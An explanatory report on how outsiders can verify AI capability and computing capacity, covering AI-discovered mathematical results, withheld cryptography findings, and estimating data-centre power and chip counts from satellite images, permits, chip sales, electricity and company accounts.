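The autumn's results also mattered for algorithms, but mainly in theory. In October OpenAI published a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, in slightly fewer steps than researchers had thought possible for large inputs. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the new number of steps as proportional to n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, compared with n × log n before. For a billion inputs, that saves far less than one step in a billion, and Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm in practice soon. METR's finding about working software,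 such as Stockfish and Gurobi, therefore still stands until someone updates those records.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and hidden capability

Many of these discoveries came from models that outsiders couldn't use, but a company that announces a checkable result still shows that one of its systems can produce it.

One example is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether n variables, each true or false, can be set to satisfy a long list of conditions that each involve three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods were much faster, but each additional variable still multiplied the worst-case work by some fixed factor. The hypothesis held that this would be true of any method. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarises it as the claim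 that the worst-case time is exponential.

Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The title's o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, the number of variables, so the average percentage increase in running time per added variable shrinks towards zero as problems get larger. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, and Anthropic posted the paper, which includes a Lean proof, about ten days later. The site hosting the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated, with human understanding of only "some parts".

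OpenAI announced its own refutation at the same time. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a weaker theorem than the one it announced, and that Anthropic had AI models compare its formal proof with the printed one. Readers therefore need to look at the formal statement to know exactly what the machine-checked part establishes.

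Outsiders could conclude from the refutation that by mid-October at least one model could do research of this quality. They couldn't tell how often it succeeded, whether it could do something harder, or whether a released model could have done the same. Discoveries set a lower bound on hidden capability but no upper bound. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make important contributions to mathematics, but leaves open how reliably it can do so. A company that reports no discoveries may have made none, or it may have decided not to publish them.

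### When a company withholds the discovery

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government but didn't publish the methods, the affected algorithms or the exact dates of discovery. There's a good reason for the secrecy, since the details could help attackers, but it means the public can't check the discovery as it can check a Lean proof.

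The best outside confirmation came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse said the threat concerned algorithms now in use but wouldn't name them. The centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it to the US National Security Agency (NSA). His confirmation is therefore much better evidence that the weakness is real than that AI found it in the way the companies describe. The NSA did say that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries.

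The companies' actions are some evidence that the problem is real. Both moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, despite the expense. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the switch.

Companies could offer stronger evidence without revealing their methods. For example, a company that had broken a digital signature scheme could forge a signature for a test key that outsiders had generated. But this would reveal which scheme was vulnerable, which may be unsafe while people still rely on it. A safer option would be to publish a digital fingerprint of the findings now, and the findings themselves once users have replaced the affected systems. This would prove that the company had the findings when it published the fingerprint, but not how much of the work AI had done.

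## Estimating data-centre capacity from satellite images and permits

Companies can hide a discovery more easily than a large data centre, which shows up in satellite images and public records. Epoch AI uses these sources to estimate the computing capacity of individual sites. In early December 2026, its database covered 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power, the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. The largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts (MW), enough for a city the size of San Diego.

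### Finding a site and dating its construction

The search for data centres usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or someone else's list of sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

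A data centre can look like a warehouse from above, so analysts look for its cooling and power equipment. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually on the roof or beside the building. Backup generators stand in rows along the walls. In the United States, the substation that connects the site to the grid looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but in China it is often inside its own building. To count fans, analysts have to buy images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites show cleared land and new buildings.

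Repeated images show when crews cleared the land, finished the roofs and installed the cooling, but it is harder to tell when the computers inside started working. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, the third and fourth buildings looked complete on March 24, 2026. But Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 MW was operational, which is only enough for the first two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* therefore dates the start of the third and fourth to late May. It counts the last two of the eight buildings, a quarter of the site's listed 824 MW, as running since November 1. Oracle had given no date for them, so this is an extrapolation from how long the third building took.

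### What permits add

American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air. The application usually lists the number and size of the generators and may include blueprints or the number of planned buildings.

For Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from the state's environment agency, lists 81 large generators for the first two buildings. The applicant is Westwood Solutions LLC, so a search of the state's records for "Google" could miss it. At full output, the generators burn fuel containing about 2,016 million BTU an hour, or 591 MW of heat. Diesel generators typically turn 35% to 40% of that into electricity, which gives 207 to 236 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the two buildings have 158 MW of IT power, or about 190 MW with cooling and other overheads, so the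 generators could carry the whole load with some to spare. But Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak demand, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

Permits can also reveal plans before construction starts. The Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's July 2026 notice, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, lists 76 more large generators and 24 more cooling towers proposed for the Omaha site. The generators would be enough for about two more buildings like the first pair, and the towers for more than three. Epoch AI expects two more buildings.

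### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling capacity indicates how much power its computers can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

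Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system must also remove. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is normally the energy a whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computers use. Peak PUE compares maximum capacities instead, and tends to be slightly higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information about a site.

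Epoch AI illustrates the model with a building in Omaha that has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. Epoch AI compares this with a permit document, which lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. By an industry rule of thumb, each 3 gallons a minute corresponds to one "ton" of cooling-tower capacity, which removes 4,396 watts of heat. The permitted flow therefore corresponds to a capacity of 144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts, or 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of the model's estimate.

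The match is less convincing than it looks because, in the NDEE fact sheet, 144,480 gallons a minute is the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Each tower has two cells, each rated at 5,160 gallons a minute, so seven towers could remove only about 106 MW of heat. Either Epoch AI modelled all 14 towers but described only seven in its caption, or its estimate for seven towers was twice what it should have been.

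The database entry seems sound. It gives each of the first two buildings 79 MW of IT power, which fits 106 MW of cooling much better than 211 MW, and the generators also support the lower figure. (Cleanview, a commercial tracker, lists the site's third building at 87 MW on its *Omaha* page but doesn't explain how it derived that number.) But Omaha can't count as a near-perfect test of the cooling model until Epoch AI clarifies which towers it included.

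### From megawatts to chips

The next step is to work out how many AI chips the power could run:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum rated power of the AI chip alone. The server overhead accounts for the power used by the rest of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized server with 72 AI chips, the two overheads multiply to 1.74.

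To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. It uses the speed for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which it believes most frontier training runs use:

H100e = chip quantity × operations per second per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

A building at Abilene has 103 MW of IT power. DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* gives each chip's power as 1,200 watts, and NVIDIA lists the whole server's speed as 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic, so Epoch AI halves it.

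| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 103,000,000 W / (1,200 W × 1.74) | about 49,300 |
| Operations per second per chip | 720 × 10¹⁵ / 72 / 2 | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| H100e per chip | 5 × 10¹⁵ / (1.979 × 10¹⁵) | about 2.53 |
| H100e per building | 49,300 × 2.53 | about 125,000 |

Epoch AI uses a count of 50,000 chips per building and gets 127,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's "GB200 superchip" contains two AI chips, so "50,000 GB200s" could also mean 100,000 chips. But 100,000 chips would need about 209 MW, twice what the building has, so the figure must refer to individual chips.

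Analysts often don't know which chips a building contains. In those cases, Epoch AI infers the type from its estimates of which chips the owner had bought by the time the building opened, usually assuming that chips go into service a quarter after they are sold. The assumed chip type can affect a building's estimated computing capacity more than the power estimate does. The three buildings now running at Google's Omaha site each have an estimated 79 MW, but the first adds 40,000 H100 equivalents to the site's total, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000. The third opened about two years after the first, and Epoch AI assumes that Google filled it with newer chips.

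H100e also leaves out several factors that affect a chip's performance. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists memory size, how fast the chip can read its memory, and software. Two sites with the same H100e could therefore take quite different times to train the same model.

### How accurate the estimates are

The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison, such as estimates of IT power from a known number of chips. Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on those same figures after finding larger errors, so it is probably less accurate on new sites than this range implies. Setting aside some sites before the tuning would have made a fairer test. Judging by manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

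Epoch AI also expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW. This is precise enough to follow the growth of the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so a factor of 1.4 is about five months of growth. The estimates are too imprecise to rank two sites of similar size, such as Meta's Prometheus at 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta at 636 MW.

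Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six figures for facility power, some reported directly and others it estimated from the cooling equipment and the chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. It judged 147 MW the most trustworthy and consistent value, which is close to what the formula gives for 103 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4.

In September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. Crusoe, the company developing the site, had already reported 103 MW per building, so Oracle may have been repeating that design figure rather than confirming it with a new measurement.

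Estimates based on cooling equipment can be badly wrong when analysts misidentify the equipment, as happened with Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook rows of fans in an air-cooled system for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, notes that over 90% of the facility uses closed-loop dry coolers. These remove much less heat per fan than evaporative towers, so the tower model produced far too high a figure. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken estimate, and doesn't list the cooling model among its methods for the site. Epoch AI noticed the error because 1.5 GW was implausible for a building of that size, but it might have missed an error of 50%.

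### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The method also works where analysts have fewer public documents, though with wider margins of error. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) estimated the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north zone have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that they were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and excluded them. The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the remaining four buildings.

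They checked whether the buildings were in use by looking for water vapour above the towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each colour. Three buildings showed signs of operation.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that 170 MW of power is in use, much less than 286 MW. A reported 76% of server racks in the wider Horinger area are occupied, and applying that share to the four buildings reduces the total to 216 MW. Excluding the building that hadn't started yet reduces it to 170 MW. The 76% is an average for the area, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier.

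Cottier and Bye estimate that the three Horinger buildings run about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 of the older 910B, for a total of 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). They put this at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI has since listed Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%. Even the top of the interval is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, so Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 anywhere in that range. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese sites they know of are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

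### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses two sites to examine what images can establish. One is a 100 MW data centre that the developer Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion that August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but its schedule also slipped, from a promised opening by the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the initial phase.

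The second site is Colossus, the earlier Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. Officials had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a plane in April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image that October showed 12. Power is harder to estimate than the number of turbines. The assessment puts Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus at roughly 200 to 500 MW, which includes the published capacity of 300 MW but is too wide a range to confirm it.

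The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are better for following a data centre's construction than for measuring what happens inside it afterwards. It cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from images. The Federation agrees that images can't show chips but argues that they are still useful for broad estimates of capacity. Its assessment was written by someone who had helped label images for Epoch AI's database, so it isn't a fully independent review of Epoch's method.

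Epoch AI's forecasts can also be checked against later evidence. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025), Epoch AI predicted when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. The last column below estimates facility power by adding Epoch AI's range for overheads, 20% to 50%, to the latest IT power.

| Site | Forecast for reaching 1 GW | Latest IT power (MW) | Implied facility power (MW) |
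|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic–Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 | 1,240–1,560 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 | 1,500–1,870 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026 (borderline) | 636 | 760–950 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 | 810–1,010 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 824 | 990–1,240 |

By these figures, Fayetteville still hadn't reached 1 GW in early December, and Prometheus probably hadn't either. At 147 MW per building, Abilene needed seven buildings to pass 1 GW, which puts the date in November, about four months late. Some of the shortfall may come from revised estimates of the sites' size rather than slow construction. Companies also change their plans. Microsoft redesigned the later phases of Fairwater Wisconsin, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* mentions that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. A forecast from permits and half-finished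 buildings is therefore much weaker evidence than a count of equipment already in place.

### What the database misses

Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in use, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The world total comes from estimates of chip sales, because satellite images can't be used to count sites nobody has found. The interval puts world capacity at 1.3 to 3.3 times the capacity in the database.

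Coverage was about 15% in November 2025, when the database included 13 American sites. Much of the growth in its total since then comes from adding sites that already existed, so the total can't be used to measure how fast the world's capacity is growing. The history of individual sites is a better guide to that growth.

Many of the missing sites are probably small. Data centres below 100 MW attract less news coverage and may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, but together they add up to significant capacity. Other sites are hard to measure even after analysts find them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't work for them, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Clouds can hide a site for long periods, and a single recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars.

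Permit records are also incomplete. Some local governments don't put them online, and the rules differ widely between countries. A company can also spread a project across jurisdictions, and someone who checks only one will miss part of it. TechSpot reports that to power Colossus 2 in Tennessee, xAI put gas turbines over the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster.

A company that wanted to hide capacity could also put cooling equipment indoors, use many small sites or file permits through little-known subsidiaries. Exaggerating capacity is harder because a convincing fake would need real cooling units, generators and a substation. A company could do it more cheaply by building the site and leaving some of it empty, or by filling it with older chips than analysts assume. Images of the outside would look much the same, although heat or moving fans could show whether at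 least part of the building was running.

Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not reveal who uses the site. AI companies rent computers from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often on secret terms. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative" and lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as "likely" users of Fairwater Wisconsin, without dividing the capacity between them. Outsiders also cannot tell from satellite images whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

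## Checking computing estimates against chip sales, electricity and spending

Chip sales offer another way to estimate the AI industry's computing power. A total based on sales includes chips in data centres that nobody has found, which a site-by-site count leaves out, but it doesn't show where the chips went or whether anyone has switched them on. Comparing the two totals can expose mistakes, because a company's sites shouldn't hold more chips than the company has bought.

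Epoch AI compared its estimate of Oracle's chip purchases with its estimate of the computing capacity at Oracle's Abilene site. It estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and that Abilene had about 250,000 H100e by September. Abilene was Oracle's largest project and served its largest customer, so it could plausibly have taken half the chips. An estimate of 600,000 H100e at Abilene would have suggested that at least one of the figures was wrong.

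The two totals aren't fully independent, though. Epoch AI often uses its estimates of who bought which chips to infer what a data centre contains, and it estimates how many chips xAI owns from the size of xAI's data centres. An error in one database can therefore reappear in the other.

### From Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft's chips

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, but the company rarely discloses how many it has sold. Epoch AI estimates sales by dividing Nvidia's revenue by its chip prices. The table applies this method to the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025, using central values. Nvidia's main products that year were its Hopper chips, the H100 and the similar H200. It also sold the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, and the first chips of its next generation, Blackwell.

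| Step | Calculation | Result | Source of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from computing products | | $102.3 billion | Nvidia's annual accounts |
| Remove software and cloud services | × 97% | $99.2 billion | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Remove H20 sales | − $13.3 billion | $85.9 billion | Epoch AI's estimate from Nvidia's sales to China |
| Remove Blackwell sales | − $11 billion | $74.9 billion | Nvidia's comments on its results |
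| Number of Hopper chips | ÷ $28,200 | 2.66 million | Press and analysts' reports of prices |
| Microsoft's share | × 21% | 558,000 | Bloomberg's and Omdia's estimates |
| Adjust for large buyers' discount | × 1.03 to 1.06 | 575,000 to 591,000 | Price estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis |

Outside auditors check the annual accounts of listed American companies, so the revenue in the first row is reliable. Most of the other inputs are estimates. Epoch AI thinks the average Hopper price in 2024 was between $25,000 and $32,000, which puts the number of chips between 2.3 and 3.0 million. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips that year, 16% to 18% fewer than in the last row. But Epoch AI also used Omdia's figure to arrive at the 21%, so it isn't an independent check.

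A statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provides a better check. He said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China up to that October. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.53 H100 equivalents, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's. Epoch AI had raised its Hopper price estimates partly because of Huang's statement, so the Hopper comparison is not fully independent.

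In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end of most 90% confidence intervals is about twice the lower end. Growth rates are more reliable than the totals, because a price estimate that is always 10% too high lowers every quarter's count by the same proportion and so doesn't change the growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

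Estimates for different owners also share errors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that two companies' confidence intervals can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more Nvidia chips. If Nvidia sold more chips than Epoch AI thinks, both companies probably have more, and their order stays the same.

### Custom chips and production limits

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Neither company publishes how many TPUs Google buys. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year and has said that custom AI chips make up 65% to 70% of such revenue, or about $8 to $8.5 billion that year. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

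The price of a TPU is much less certain. Epoch AI adds up the cost of making one and assumes that Broadcom keeps about 60% of the selling price as gross profit. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $1,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put this example price between $2,000 and about $2,860. For the seventh-generation TPU, Epoch AI's central estimate is $12,000, while one research firm's is $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

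In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, but a month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Epoch AI had extrapolated from two large campuses with about 1.03 million chips between them. It assumed that these campuses held 70% to 85% of the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Those ranges alone allow totals from about 1.35 to 2.46 million. The campus estimates may have been accurate, but dividing by two uncertain shares magnified the error.

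A forecast based on production limits did better. AI chips need fast memory and special packaging that connects it to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only three companies make the memory and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging. A company can't sell more chips than its suppliers can package, so analysts who know how TSMC has divided its capacity can estimate the most chips a company could sell. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley used such information to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI considers this consistent with Amazon's total of 1.4 million, which also includes chips from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the reverse calculation, which estimates the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed for a given number of chips.

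Estimates for Chinese chips rest almost entirely on analysts' work. For Huawei's 910C, they range from about 300,000 to 653,000 chips in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records can help show which countries chips end up in, but smugglers don't declare their cargo honestly. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 and 2025 they brought Nvidia chips with the computing power of between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China. Nvidia had officially sold the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s there since 2022. Sales data includes the smuggled chips in the world total, but lists them under the wrong buyers.

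### Chips sold and chips in use

Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which is often a company that assembles servers. Building the servers and installing them in a data centre can take weeks or months more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of these were running by then if the delay is three months, and only about 12 million if it is six. The delay has such a large effect because sales are growing fast, so a large share of all AI chips is always new. A count of working data centres should therefore be compared with 12 to 16 million H100e, not 20 million.

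Figures published by CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, can be used to check the method of estimating chip numbers from power capacity. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI's formula for data centres gives 1,454 watts for the same type of chip, a difference of about 1%. CoreWeave reported the chip and capacity figures itself, but in a filing for investors before it listed its shares, and false statements in such filings carry legal penalties.

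Epoch AI reports that data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. The 99 sites in its database have about 20.4 GW of capacity, including cooling and other overheads, so they probably draw 12 to 16 GW on average.

### Electricity as a sign of use

Meter readings would show how busy a data centre is, but they usually belong to the utility and its customer. Grid operators publish demand for whole regions, which makes it hard to pick out one site's use. Even with the utility's records, an analyst could struggle to identify an unknown AI site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centres use a lot of power, with little change between day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 American cryptocurrency mines with an estimated capacity of 10.3 GW. Meter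 records would be more useful at a site that analysts have already found, where a jump in demand would confirm that a new building had started operating.

Requests to connect to the grid appear earlier. Epoch AI learns about planned data centres from reports of large new loads from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States. But a request is only evidence of a plan, because developers may ask for more power than they will need or apply in several places before choosing one.

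Grid data also leaves out electricity that a company generates itself. American air-quality permits cover gas turbines as well as backup generators, so permit records can fill part of this gap. They put a limit on how much power the approved turbines can produce but don't show how often the turbines run. A company may also install more turbines than officials approved, as the photographs of Colossus showed.

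Heat is more direct evidence of use, and thermal satellite images can help tell a working building from an empty one. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), which sells these images, released one of a bitcoin-mining company's data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Each pixel covers about 3.5 metres. Cooling units, transformers and electrical yards were visibly warm in some parts of the site, while other parts looked dormant.

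SatVu's announcement doesn't convert the heat into megawatts or compare the image with meter readings, and the company has an interest in promoting the technique. The Rockdale image shows a bitcoin mine, so it doesn't establish how well the method works on AI sites. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine when AI data centres start operating, which suggests the images are useful for that. A proper test would compare thermal images of several AI sites, including some that were only partly busy, with their metered power at the same hour.

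### What company accounts add

Listed companies publish their capital expenditure (capex), the money they spend on buildings and equipment. In 2025, Microsoft spent about $110 billion, Google about $90 billion and Meta $72 billion. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters ending in November 2025. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects the 14 largest listed data-centre operators to spend nearly $750 billion in 2026, up from just under $450 billion in 2025.

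Audited spending figures are harder to misstate than claims in a product announcement, because auditors check a sample of the payments, executives can be prosecuted for false accounts, and one company's spending should match another's revenue. Accounts can also be used to check news reports. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for the Abilene data center. Epoch AI points out that this many chips should have cost about $20 billion, and that Oracle's total capital spending was too small to cover $40 billion of Nvidia equipment for one project.

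Spending can also give a rough upper limit on new capacity. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Meta's $72 billion could have paid for at most about 1.9 GW in 2025, or 2.8 GW if Meta had leased all the buildings and bought only the equipment. Meta could have added more capacity than this, because it also rents computing power from other companies and shares ownership of some projects with outside investors. Still, a claim that Meta had bought 10 GW of AI capacity that year would have been very hard to reconcile with its accounts.

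The main weakness of capex figures is that they mix AI with other business. Amazon spends the most of these companies, but a large minority of the money goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Microsoft's and Meta's accounts are easier to interpret because both rely mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. When Epoch AI assumed that Meta had kept its 11% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia appeared to fall in 2025. This seemed unlikely during a rapid expansion of AI, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

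Capex can also be hard to match to what a company is building or running at a given time. Companies publish it weeks after each quarter ends, so it leaves out the latest spending, and it may include money for land and chips that won't be in use for months.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so the chips appear in other companies' accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's use in two ways. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which converts to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. Its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for the year, divided by typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000. The close match for 2025 supports the conversions, but it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's power figure, because the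 spending figure probably came from inside the company too.

For Anthropic, the spending and power figures conflict. Its reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's, but its estimated power at the end of the year was 1.4 GW, 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI treats the power estimate with caution because it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a rival. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

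Power and sales data also don't show how an owner divides its chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but about half of that went to its cloud business. The rest went to Google DeepMind and other internal uses, such as content recommendation. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's total. Tenants can also change without any visible sign. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI.

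Electricity use doesn't show how much computing goes to training rather than serving customers either. A 100-day training run at 40% of peak speed would take about 6 × 10²⁶ operations if it used 5% of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, and about 3.6 × 10²⁷ if it used 30%. OpenAI's installed capacity would be the same in both cases, and its electricity use could be too if the other chips were busy serving users.

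Even a correct figure for training compute wouldn't determine how capable the model is, because some labs' algorithms are more efficient than others'. Measuring computing capacity in H100 equivalents also misses some improvements in hardware. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, which matter a lot when a model is serving users.

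### How much remote sensing can verify

Researchers who study international agreements on AI face a harder version of the same problem, because a government might hide its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find a facility above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e, if nobody is trying to conceal it. They cite a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The threshold is based on that one analysis, so it may be possible to find smaller sites with more effort.

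Data centres below a certain size are hard to detect for physical reasons. A site with 1,000 H100e can use the same type of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100e can fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. Even the largest of these would have about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so the uncertainty matters more for enforcing a treaty than for tracking the biggest American data centres.

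Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect tracing chips from the factory to be a more reliable way to find hidden capacity than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and one training run could be spread across many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. These figures are apparently in H100 equivalents, since the total matches Epoch AI's figure in that unit. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

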